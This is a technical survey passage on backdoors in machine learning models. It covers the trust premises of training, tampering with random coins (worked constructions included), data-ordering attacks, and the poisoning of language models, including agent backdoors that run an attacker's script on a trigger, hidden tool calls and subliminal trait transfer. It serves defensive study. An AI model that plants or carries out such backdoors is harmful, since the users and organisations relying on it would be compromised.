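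The proofs of undetectability don't weaken this argument. They show that a client can't recognise a backdoor in a model the provider could have tampered with. The independence argument applies when the provider had no such opportunity, and it doesn't depend on inspecting the finished model. It also needs no cryptographic assumption, because the two probabilities are exactly equal even if the provider has unlimited computing power.

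However, independence has to come from the way the user obtains the inputs, because testing them can't establish it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to make random coins that depend on a backdoor key but that, under standard assumptions, no efficient test can tell from honest ones. A user who trained with such coins from the provider would get a backdoored model even if the coins had passed every test the user ran.

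### Six premises

The argument requires the user to vouch for all five inputs, and also for what happens to the weights after training. That makes six premises:

- Data: nobody with a backdoor key has chosen or altered the training examples or their labels.
- Code: the same is true of the training program, the software libraries it uses, its settings and the network's architecture.
- Starting weights: if training begins from an earlier model, nobody with a key has shaped that model. If the starting weights are random, they depend on the coins.
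- Random coins: they come from a source that no attacker can influence.
- Machine: it runs the program as written, on the inputs the user supplied.
- Delivery: the model that the user puts into service is the one that training produced.

An attacker can hide a backdoor in the structure of a network as well as in its weights. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call these architectural backdoors in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and note that the attacker needs access to the model's design or training environment.

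The table shows which premise each kind of attack has to break.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | Premise it breaks | Covered by "trusted compute and data"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples, as in BadNets | Training data | Data | Yes |
| Architectural backdoor or doctored training program | Program, settings or network design | Code | No |
| Backdoored model that the user trains further | Weights before training | Starting weights | No |
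| White-box backdoors of 2022 | Random draws | Random coins | No |
| Substitution by whoever runs the job | Anything the job reads or writes | Machine | Yes |
| Signature check or Sparse Backdoor added to a finished model | Finished model | Delivery | No |
| Ordinary adversarial example | Only the input to the finished model | None | No |

"Trusted compute and data" therefore names two of the six premises. Read broadly, "compute" might also include the software on the machine, its random number generator and the disk that stores the result. But a company could follow the advice literally by buying servers and collecting its own records, and still get its code and starting weights from strangers by downloading someone else's training script and a public model.

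The protection depends on all six premises, so an attacker needs to break only one. In the 2022 white-box attacks, the provider runs the prescribed algorithm on the client's specified data and tampers only with the algorithm's randomness. The proofs cover only special kinds of network, but for those networks the backdoor works fully even though the other five premises hold.

### Buying computation and buying expertise

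A client who buys only computation can choose the data, code, starting weights and randomness itself. The only remaining doubts are whether the machine ran the training as specified and whether the provider delivered the resulting model. The proofs of honest training that Goldwasser and colleagues discuss would suit this client. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, but the client would not have to buy its own machines.

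Such a proof is of little use to a client who buys expertise, because the provider also wrote the recipe that the training followed. Training on the client's premises doesn't solve the problem either. If the bank buys its own servers, keeps its loan records in-house and hires Snoogle to write the training program, it has trusted compute and data, but Snoogle can still write the signature check into the program.

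The bank could have its own engineers read the program. But a good expert may have honest reasons for an unusual architecture or an odd-looking constant, and a bank whose engineers could judge those reasons might not need Snoogle. Goldwasser and colleagues leave this case to future work.

The risk is smaller if the provider has few choices to make. Suppose Snoogle may only pick one of N published recipes and the bank supplies everything else. Snoogle can pick the recipe that happens to suit its key best. By the union bound (the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances), its chance of fooling the model is at most N times a stranger's chance with the most favourable recipe. With 1,000 recipes and a stranger's chance of one in a billion, Snoogle's chance is at most one in a million.

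This bound is useful for triggers such as signatures, which almost never fool an independent model. It is worthless if a stranger can already fool the model one time in ten. It also fails if Snoogle may write arbitrary code, since a thousand bytes of code can take 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different values. A client that needs advice should therefore prefer a choice among published methods to a custom program, and should generate the random bits itself.

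### What researchers and governments recommend

Few of the researchers who found these attacks tell users to do all their own training. Gu and colleagues conclude from BadNets that clients should choose a trustworthy provider, and call for secure methods of outsourcing training. Goldwasser and colleagues say that anyone using a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a planted backdoor. They propose verifying the training or neutralising possible backdoors, which would let clients continue to outsource.

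In response to the 2022 results, Vassilev and colleagues write that preventing insider threats throughout the supply chain will become more important if such backdoors prove practical. They overstate the results by calling the backdoors "information-theoretically undetectable", which would mean that even unlimited computing power could not find them. Goldwasser and colleagues claim only that no efficient test can find them.

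Vassilev and colleagues also suggest guarding against an attacker who controls the training program's source code or settings by adapting methods that other fields use to verify programs, but they warn that the randomness in training makes this difficult. In the meantime, they recommend treating models as untrusted components and limiting the damage their outputs can do. For the bank, that might mean having a person review every loan above a certain amount.

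Official guidance on training data comes closest to the usual advice. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, covers both data and computing infrastructure. It recommends that organisations:

- use data from authoritative sources and trace where it came from
- sign the original dataset, and have whoever changes it sign the new version
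- record changes in a ledger that allows additions but no deletions
- process the data in secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer.

For users who start from another company's foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt), the NSA recommends asking the developer to certify that the training data contained nothing known to be compromised. This is a weak safeguard against a dishonest developer, who could lie. The certificate also covers only the data, so a developer who had tampered with the randomness used in training could sign it truthfully.

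The most recent joint guidance on the wider supply chain is NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre published this edition in March 2026 with agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It covers data, models, software, hardware and third-party services. It is meant for both organisations that outsource everything and those that develop models in-house, and does not recommend one approach over the other.

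The measures that NCSC-NZ recommends address five of the six premises:

- Data: use reputable sources, and quarantine and test outside data before using it.
- Code: scan software for malware and keep a list of all its components.
- Starting weights: choose models whose makers disclose the sources of their training data, and test how the models behave.
- Machine: require signed drivers and firmware, and check the software that starts the computer.
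- Delivery: verify files with checksums and keep a register of approved model versions.

The guidance doesn't cover the random coins. It warns that a checksum only confirms that a file matches what its source published, so it doesn't detect changes made before publication.

NCSC-NZ also recommends reproducible builds, in which a developer releases a model's components and instructions so that users can build the model themselves and compare checksums. This would expose a malicious file on a download site. But if the developer used tampered random numbers to make the initial weights and included those weights among the components, every user who followed the instructions exactly would build the same backdoor and, on suitable hardware, get a matching checksum. Running the training themselves would not protect these users, because they would still be using the developer's inputs.

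NIST is preparing further guidance, the Cyber AI Profile. In the preliminary draft, according to the National Law Review, NIST asks organisations to verify training data as rigorously as software and hardware. The draft was open for comment until 30 January 2026, and NIST still listed the profile as a draft in August 2026, when it published *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026).

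### Adversarial examples remain

If a model is trained independently of the provider, the provider can attack it only as well as a stranger could, but strangers can fool many models with adversarial examples. Gu and colleagues call these "bugs in non-malicious models", and trusted training doesn't fix them. Some of the Sparse Backdoor triggers also fooled clean models, but their designers had access to the clean model's encoder. Someone who had never seen the model would probably do worse.

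A former provider may know more than other outsiders. If Snoogle trained the bank's previous classifier, it has seen the loan records and knows which methods work on them. It could train a similar model, search it for adversarial examples and try them on the bank's new classifier. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack transferable when it works on models other than the one where the attacker found it. Snoogle's advantage comes from this information, so a competitor with the same information would have it too.

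Trusted training makes robustness tests more informative. If Snoogle supplied the model, the bank learns little from failing to find small input changes that flip decisions, because a key holder may succeed where every efficient search fails. If the model is independent of everyone's keys, an attacker also has to search, so the bank's failure to find such changes is reasonable evidence that an attacker with similar tools, computing power and access to the model would struggle too.

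### The user's own staff

The independence argument applies to anyone who might hold a backdoor key, including the user's employees. Bank employees have to collect the data, write the program, set the random seed, run the machines and copy the finished file to the server that uses it. Any of them can break one of the argument's premises, and the proofs of undetectability hold no matter who plants the backdoor. A commenter on security writer Bruce Schneier's blog post *Undetectable Backdoors in Machine-Learning Models* (2022) imagined an insider at a credit card company who trains a fraud detector to ignore certain frauds, and thought the financial incentive would be nearly impossible to remove.

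Outsourcing doesn't avoid this problem, because even an honest provider can hire a dishonest engineer. A client that trains its own model relies on people it has selected and can supervise, and probably on fewer of them. But a small firm may have only one person who understands the training, so nobody else can check that person's work. It might be safer with a large provider whose engineers review each other's changes.

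The NSA advises organisations to protect data against insiders from the moment it arrives. The signed ledger it describes is meant to stop any one party from altering data without leaving a trace, and a company could keep similar records for its code and finished weights. Such records show who made a change, which may deter tampering and help a later investigation, but they don't reveal a backdoor hidden in a change that looks routine.

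Putting a different employee in charge of each premise is not enough either. An attacker needs to break only one premise, so any of these employees could plant a backdoor alone. At least two people should share control of each input, and the second has to help choose it, since inspecting the result may reveal nothing. For the random coins, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a protocol in which several servers generate them jointly, assuming at least one server is honest. Several employees could each run one of the servers.

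## Tampering with the random numbers alone

Snoogle could run the bank's own code on the bank's own data and still plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues built two such white-box backdoors, each for a different kind of small network, and proved that they stay hidden even if Snoogle hands over the random numbers along with the model and the training data.

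In both constructions, the attacker draws the random numbers in a way that hides a secret pattern in them, and no efficient test can distinguish them from honestly drawn numbers. No efficient test can recognise the finished model either. If one could, anyone could detect the tampered numbers by running the honest training with them and applying the test to the resulting model.

### Random Fourier features

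Random Fourier features are a cheap way to train a classifier with curved boundaries between its classes. The first layer consists of random numbers that never change. For an input x with d entries, feature i is

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where the d entries of gᵢ come from the standard normal distribution and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. The classifier answers with the sign of the weighted sum w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x), and training adjusts only the weights w.

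To plant the backdoor, the attacker chooses a secret vector ω and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·ω is almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers, such as 3.5 or −0.5. The trigger adds ω to the input. If gᵢ·ω is 3.5, this turns the angle inside the cosine by three and a half full circles. The full circles have no effect and the half circle reverses the sign, so a feature of 0.81 becomes −0.81. Every feature changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, whatever weights training produced. The backdoor therefore works even if the client insists on a training method designed to resist adversarial examples. It fails only on inputs so close to the boundary that tiny rounding errors matter.

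Honest vectors gᵢ form a round cloud of points. The tampered ones lie in thin parallel layers within the same cloud, visible only along the direction ω. Cryptographers call these layers Gaussian pancakes. Distinguishing tampered vectors from honest ones is a version of a problem called continuous learning with errors. Earlier work had shown that an efficient solution to this problem would give an efficient way to find approximately shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Even quantum computers are assumed to be unable to do this efficiently, and cryptography designed to withstand them relies on the same kind of assumption.

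To keep the trigger small, the attacker plants the layers in only a few randomly chosen entries of each gᵢ and fills the rest with ordinary normally distributed numbers. But the underlying lattice problem then has only as many dimensions as there are chosen entries. If the trigger changes about 30 entries of a million-entry input, the proof relies on a 30-dimensional lattice problem, which an ordinary computer can solve. A tester would still have to find the right entries, but the proof doesn't show that this is hard.

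As with Sparse Backdoor, anyone who has a triggered input and the original can copy the trigger. The key to this 2022 construction also gives little advantage, because outsiders can do better without it, a finding that Bogdanov and colleagues credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. A rough calculation suggests why. Adding 1 to a single entry of x turns the angle in each cosine by a different random amount, often a large part of a circle. This scrambles the features, so the new sum has roughly an even chance of having the opposite sign. An outsider who tries a few entries will probably flip the answer with a change of length 1, whereas ω has a length of more than 2. The proof of undetectability still holds, but strangers would be as much of a threat as Snoogle to a bank that used this classifier.

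### A one-layer ReLU network

The other 2022 construction uses ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The network averages ReLU(gᵢ·x) over m random vectors gᵢ and outputs yes if the average is above a threshold, which is the only value that training sets.

The attacker draws the vectors gᵢ with extra variance along a secret sparse direction s. This is the pattern from the Sparse PCA problem, which Sparse Backdoor later planted in finished classifiers. The proof relies on the same conjecture about groups hidden in random graphs. The trigger adds λs to the input for some number λ. This raises the average, so it can turn a no into a yes but not the reverse.

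If gᵢ·x is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average after the ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. An ordinary input of length 1 has σ = 1 and an average of about 0.4. If the variance along s is 2 instead of 1, and λ = 2, the triggered input has σ² = 1 + 2² × 2 = 9, and the average triples to about 1.2. But someone without the key can also triple the average by adding about 2.8 to a single entry, because the average is hardly more than a measure of the input's length, so the key saves its holder little effort. Goldwasser and colleagues present this construction as evidence that their recipe is general, and say they did not try to optimise it.

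### A secret vector in the first layer

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues described a backdoor for deep networks whose key is worth far more. Their networks compute

M(x) = f(Ax),

where the input x is a list of n whole numbers, A is a matrix of random normal numbers with m rows and n columns, and f is the rest of the network. There are far fewer rows than columns, so the first layer compresses the input. Random matrices of this kind are a standard way to shrink data, since they roughly preserve the distances between inputs. Training never changes A, but it may adjust f.

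The attacker draws A as follows:

1. Choose a secret vector z by tossing a coin for each of its n entries, which are +1 or −1. This is the backdoor key.
2. For each row, draw a target b at random from a narrow range around zero, between −κ√n and κ√n, where κ is a small number.
3. Draw the row a from the normal distribution, subject to the condition a·z = b.

For the last step, the attacker can draw an ordinary row g and correct it:

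a = g − ((g·z − b)/n) z.

Take a row with four entries, g = (0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 0.8), the key z = (1, −1, 1, 1) and the target b = 0.01. Then g·z = 0.5 + 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 2.8, and the correction factor is (2.8 − 0.01)/4 = 0.6975. Subtracting 0.6975 times z from g gives

a = (−0.1975, −0.5025, −0.3975, 0.1025).

As a check, a·z = −0.1975 + 0.5025 − 0.3975 + 0.1025 = 0.01.

To use the backdoor, the attacker adds the key to the input, x′ = x + z. Since Ax′ = Ax + Az and Az is almost zero, the first layer gives nearly the same output for x′ as for x. With x = (10, 20, 30, 40), the altered input x′ is (11, 19, 31, 41). The tampered row gives −19.85 for x and −19.84 for x′, while the uncorrected row g would have given 22 and 24.8. The rest of the network therefore receives almost the same numbers for both inputs and gives almost the same answers.

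The correction is large in this example only because the row is short. In a row of n entries, g·z is typically around √n, so the correction shifts each entry by about 1/√n. With 784 entries, the shift is about 0.04, compared with a standard deviation of 1 for the entries.

### Why the weights look honest

For a single row, choosing z means dividing n numbers into two groups with nearly equal totals. There are 2ⁿ ways to divide them, so almost every honest row has some extremely even divisions, but they are hard to find. The attacker avoids the search by choosing the division first and then the numbers. With m rows, the same division has to balance all of them. Almost every honest matrix still has such a z as long as κ is at least about 2^(−n/m).

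The attacker's matrices don't exactly follow the honest distribution. Let N(A) be the number of vectors of +1s and −1s that A maps close enough to zero. Any of these vectors could have been the key, so the attacker's probability density at A is the honest density multiplied by N(A), up to a constant. The two distributions would be identical if N(A) were the same for every matrix, and Bogdanov and colleagues prove that it varies very little when m is much smaller than n.

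Total variation distance measures the remaining difference between the two distributions. It is the largest advantage any test could have in telling them apart, even with unlimited computing time. This distance is at most of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. For an input of a million numbers (n) and a first layer with 1,000 rows (m), √(m/n) is about 3%, and the logarithmic factor raises it to around 8%, ignoring constants. Training can't increase the distance, because it derives f from A by the same procedure in both cases. This part of the proof needs no cryptographic assumption.

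Adding up the squares of all the weights is a simple, quick test that comes close to this limit. Fixing a·z removes one of the n dimensions in which a row can vary, so the sum averages about mn − m instead of mn. This difference is small compared with the sum's normal variation of about √(2mn). However, the 2022 definitions require an efficient test's advantage to be negligible, and this test's advantage is not. The 2026 backdoor is therefore easier for a fast test to notice than the 2022 ones, but of these backdoors, only the 2026 one also resists a test with unlimited time.

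A client who examines the weights learns almost nothing, because honestly generated matrices also have vectors like z. A provider who tampered with A knows such a vector. If the user draws A independently, the network has the same weakness, but nobody can efficiently find a vector that exploits it. This holds even if the provider sees every entry of A, as long as the provider can't choose the random numbers.

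### How much the key is worth

Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of a backdoor as a ratio. The numerator is the smallest distance ‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ that an efficient outsider with access to the whole model can achieve by choosing two different inputs. The denominator is the largest distance ‖M(x + z) − M(x)‖ that the key holder ever gets. If the strength is 1 or less, the key is useless because an outsider does at least as well without it.

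They prove that the strength is at least about 2^(n/m), divided by √(nm) and by a factor for how much the later layers can distort distances. This requires a cryptographic assumption, again about lattices, that no efficient algorithm, given an honest A, can find a vector of small whole numbers that A sends nearly to zero.

They also tested how well existing algorithms search for such vectors by running three methods on 100-column matrices with a planted key. Method A picks the shortest column. Methods B and C come from earlier research on this problem, and the table gives the best of 100 runs for each. The numbers are the lengths of Az, so smaller is better for the attacker.

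| Rows | Planted key | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The best result of any search is between 190 million and 390 million times the planted value. A standard statistical test also showed nothing abnormal in the rows of a backdoored matrix, though it checked only whether each row's numbers followed a bell curve.

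However, the proof that the weights look honest doesn't cover these matrices. An honest matrix with 10 rows and 100 columns should have vectors z that shrink the output by a factor of about a thousand (2¹⁰), but hardly ever one that shrinks it by a factor of ten billion. A test with unlimited time could find such a vector, which would indicate that someone had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this and think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail, but they haven't proved it.

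The attacker can't make Az arbitrarily close to zero either. LLL, a classic algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, recovers the key if κ is too small. In experiments with up to 50 columns and about three times as many columns as rows, LLL failed to find the key when κ was at least 10^(−m/3). Rounding would also keep Az far above 10⁻¹⁰ in the many networks that store their weights as 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits.

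The same key can serve as a watermark. To prove ownership, the model's maker reveals z, and anyone can check with two queries that the model gives almost the same output for z as for an input of all zeros. But once z is public, anyone can use it, so Bogdanov and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the maker demonstrate knowledge of z without revealing it. Similarly, anyone who obtains both x and x′ from an attacker can use the attacker's key.

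### A demonstration on pictures of clothing

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small version for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories, each with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Their network turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for similar pictures. Its first layer is a fixed random matrix with 256 rows and 784 columns. This layer didn't make the network useless, since a simple classifier using its embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models on this dataset.

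Changing each pixel by one brightness step out of 255 would be invisible, so they added a larger multiple of z. They first made the pictures greyer to keep pixels from going beyond black or white, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, the embeddings of an ankle boot and its visibly altered copy are much closer than those of two different ankle boots. They call the experiment a proof of concept and don't report how often the attack succeeds.

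With 784 columns and 256 rows, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the key has any advantage, because 2^(n/m) is only about 8 while √(nm) is 448. The tampered weights aren't well hidden either. By the normal approximation, summing the squares of the first layer's weights would correctly classify about 58% of layers as honest or tampered, compared with 50% for guessing. Bogdanov and colleagues leave a precise estimate of the total variation distance to future work. To benefit from the theorem, an attacker would need a first layer that compresses its input much more.

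### What the 2026 attack requires

The 2022 constructions require a first layer of random normal numbers that training never changes. Most networks start from random weights and then adjust all of them, which might destroy the relation between A and z. Goldwasser and colleagues described a backdoor that survives such training as a natural goal for later research. The proofs therefore suggest that tampered random numbers could be a risk for ordinary networks, but they don't provide a ready-made attack.

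The later layers also have to be bi-Lipschitz, which means that for some positive numbers α and β,

α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖

for all u and v. The upper bound ensures that the tiny difference left by the first layer stays tiny. The lower bound prevents the later layers from making inputs look alike on their own, which would give outsiders an easy way to match the key holder. It also means that no later layer may compress its input. This rules out most classifiers, since a network that sorts pictures into ten categories has to reduce hundreds of numbers to ten at the end. That is why the demonstration used embeddings.

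Here a large change to the input leaves the output almost the same, whereas in the bank example Snoogle wants a small change to an application to flip the decision. This could still do harm in a system that compares embeddings, for example to match photographs against a list. An attacker could submit a heavily altered picture that the system treats as the original. But the attacker can't choose what the altered picture shows, because it is always the original plus a multiple of z.

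### Choosing the order of the examples

Random coins also determine the order of the training examples. Each update starts from the weights left by earlier updates, so the order affects the finished model. The number of ways to order 50,000 examples has more than 213,000 digits, so a dishonest provider has many orders to choose from.

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) describes attacks that use this freedom without changing the examples or labels. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual method of training in small batches. The simplest attacks sort the examples by the model's error on them, in ascending or descending order, or alternate between the extremes. Accuracy fell by as much as 80 percentage points in some runs and by less than 2 in others, depending on the pattern, the batch size and the task.

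A client would reject a model that had lost 80 points of accuracy, so a provider that wants to plant a backdoor has to choose the batches more carefully. Suppose it wants the traffic-sign detector to misread stop signs with yellow stickers. The provider can calculate how the weights would change if the training data included such signs with the wrong label. It can then look for a batch of clean examples that would change the weights in nearly the same way, and train on that batch next. If it finds good enough matches, the network gradually learns the backdoor, although no picture in the data has a sticker on it.

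Inspecting the dataset can't reveal this attack, because the data are clean. But the attack hasn't been proven undetectable, as the backdoors for random features have. A client who receives a record of the batches could check whether they look like an honest shuffle, for instance whether each example appears exactly once in every pass through the data.

### Where the coins can come from

Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to protect the random numbers when a client outsources only the computation. The method the client chooses has to cover every random draw, including those that set the order of the training examples.

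The client can generate the random numbers and send them to the provider as part of the input. This assumes that the client has a sound source of randomness and can tell whether the provider used the numbers it sent. For a layer that training never changes, the client can check by comparing the returned weights with the ones it supplied. This would be enough to stop both 2022 constructions and the 2026 one. The comparison doesn't work for starting weights that training adjusts, or for the order of the examples, because the client can't read either from the finished model. To check those, the client needs evidence about the whole training run.

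Alternatively, the provider can generate the coins and prove that it sampled them correctly. The proof has to cover how the provider produced the numbers, because tampered and correctly sampled numbers look the same. One practical approach would be to require that all the coins come from a short seed and a standard generator, a program that expands the seed into a long list of random-looking numbers. The client can rerun the generator with little computation and compare the results.

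The provider could still try many seeds and keep the best one, but this helps very little. With 100 rows and κ = 0.1, the chance that an honest matrix suits a particular z is about 10⁻¹¹⁰, and there are only about 2 × 10¹⁹ 64-bit seeds. This assumes that the generator is sound and that the provider didn't design it. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a precedent in cryptography, the backdoor in Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator that NIST had standardised.

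Several servers can also generate random bits jointly, using a protocol that goes back to 1981. In a simple version, each server chooses a random string of bits and publishes a commitment to it, which hides the string but prevents the server from changing it later. Once every server has published its commitment, they all reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. If even one string is truly random and independent of the others, the result is truly random too. Without the commitments, the last server to reveal its string could choose it to produce any result.

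This assumes that at least one server is honest, which the client can ensure by running one itself. It also assumes that the commitments are secure and that every server opens its own. A dishonest server can work out the result before the others do and refuse to open its commitment if the result is unfavorable. If the others start again, that server gets another draw, so they should treat a refusal as cheating and exclude the server.

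## When the training data cannot be trusted

Suppose the bank runs honest code on its own servers and draws its own random numbers, but buys extra loan records from Snoogle. Snoogle can invent records of borrowers with poor finances who asked for an amount ending in 137 and repaid on time. Through honest training on these records, the classifier learns to approve such requests, so it has a working backdoor even though the bank satisfied every premise except the one about data.

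The bank could check a few thousand records against credit files, but language model developers train on billions of documents written by strangers and can't check each one. For this reason, most recent poisoning experiments are on language models.

### How many documents an attacker needs

A language model first learns from a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. In earlier poisoning experiments, the attacker controlled a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that share is an enormous amount of text, so larger models seemed harder to poison.

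Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They normally used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per weight, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through it at random. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

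Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team tested this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is roughly how unpredictable each token is. When the trigger raised it by more than 50, the text was visibly broken.

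The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the same number of poisoned documents still worked.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, the later and much shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

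The study has two important limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues left more complex ones, such as harmful actions by agents, to later research. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic fine-tuning. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor they had planted to switch a model from English to German.

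### Backdoors that survive later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website, and the attacker could rewrite that script at any time.

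One trigger was a string of ten rare characters, which an attacker would have to place on a web page or in a file that the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a particular company's machines. Hu and colleagues also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some were sample conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others were ordinary prose, such as a changelog stating that the trigger calls for the command.

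Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. With prose documents and the file path as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. With the rare characters as the trigger, the rate for the largest model was 10.5%. With sample conversations instead of prose documents, the rates were only 3.2% for the file path and 0% for the rare characters. The researchers suggest that clean fine-tuning overwrites a habit of answering in a certain way but doesn't correct a false belief about what the trigger means.

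The poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger, and they did about as well as clean models on standard tests.

However, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, far more text than the earlier study's 250 documents. In a single run with the rare characters and only 2,500 short documents, the success rate was 1.4%, compared with 20.0% in a matching run with the full amount. Those 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, close to the total in the earlier study. An amount of poison that reliably produces gibberish right after pretraining therefore had very little effect on a more complex behaviour after fine-tuning.

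*SilentCall* (2026) used fine-tuning to plant hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-weight model, in 161 runs with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. As in the 2025 study, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The clean examples taught the model to behave normally without the trigger, so an attacker who supplied too much poisoned data would expose the backdoor.

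### The web, contractors and task vendors

Anyone can publish a web page, but it reaches the training data only if a crawler finds it and the developer's filters let it through. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a comment posted on an existing page reaches the training data. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and inserted poisoned comments into saved copies of pages.

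Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages. Of the inserted comments, 71.9% remained after text extraction, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset has to try about 190,000 random pages, or about 6,300 if they target only pages with comment sections.

That may overstate the attacker's chances, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, where moderation and spam protection would stop some comments. They also used only one set of filters, and large AI companies may use others.

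They then trained models on comments that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, poisoning 0.1% of the text raised the preference for the favoured brand by 19 percentage points. After clean fine-tuning, only 2.6 points remained. The effect faded more in larger models, whereas the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents grew stronger with size. Perhaps clean fine-tuning more easily changes a preference that shows up in ordinary answers than a response to a trigger that the clean data never contain.

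Developers also buy labels and sample answers. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often produce fine-tuning data and that an attacker could infiltrate them, though few researchers have studied how practical this is. They cite an attack by Wan and colleagues that used only 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative. Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor through preference labels, where a person marks the better of two answers.

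Vendors also sell tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and a program scores the result. A dishonest vendor who writes both the task and the scoring program could make the program give full marks for a harmful command whenever the task contains a certain phrase. This may be harder than supplying sample answers, because the model would first have to try the command on its own. Hu and colleagues trained their agents on such tasks but kept the tasks clean, so their results don't show how many tampered tasks an attacker would need.

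### Text written by another model

Many developers train on text from other models because it is cheaper than human writing. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that such text can pass on a trait of the model that wrote it, even if the text never mentions that trait. They called this subliminal learning. In the set-up described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and continues lists of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes says it loves cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-class models and a smaller open model.

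They explained it by the starting weights that teacher and student share. A simplified calculation shows the idea. Suppose both start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ that includes the love of cats. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each weight. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The inner product of this change with Δ is

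Δ·(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the inputs have nothing to do with cats. With different starting weights, the same Δ could mean something else entirely. This fits the original experiments, in which the trait hardly passed between different models.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether subliminal learning requires shared starting weights, meaning the random weights before pretraining, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They gave small language models a preference for an animal, trained students on number lists from these models, and compared them with control students trained on number lists from a model without the preference. The table counts the students that were more likely to name the animal than every control was.

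| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14 | 2.5 |

Shared starting weights make the effect much stronger in this setting but aren't necessary. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, the same starting weights gave no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

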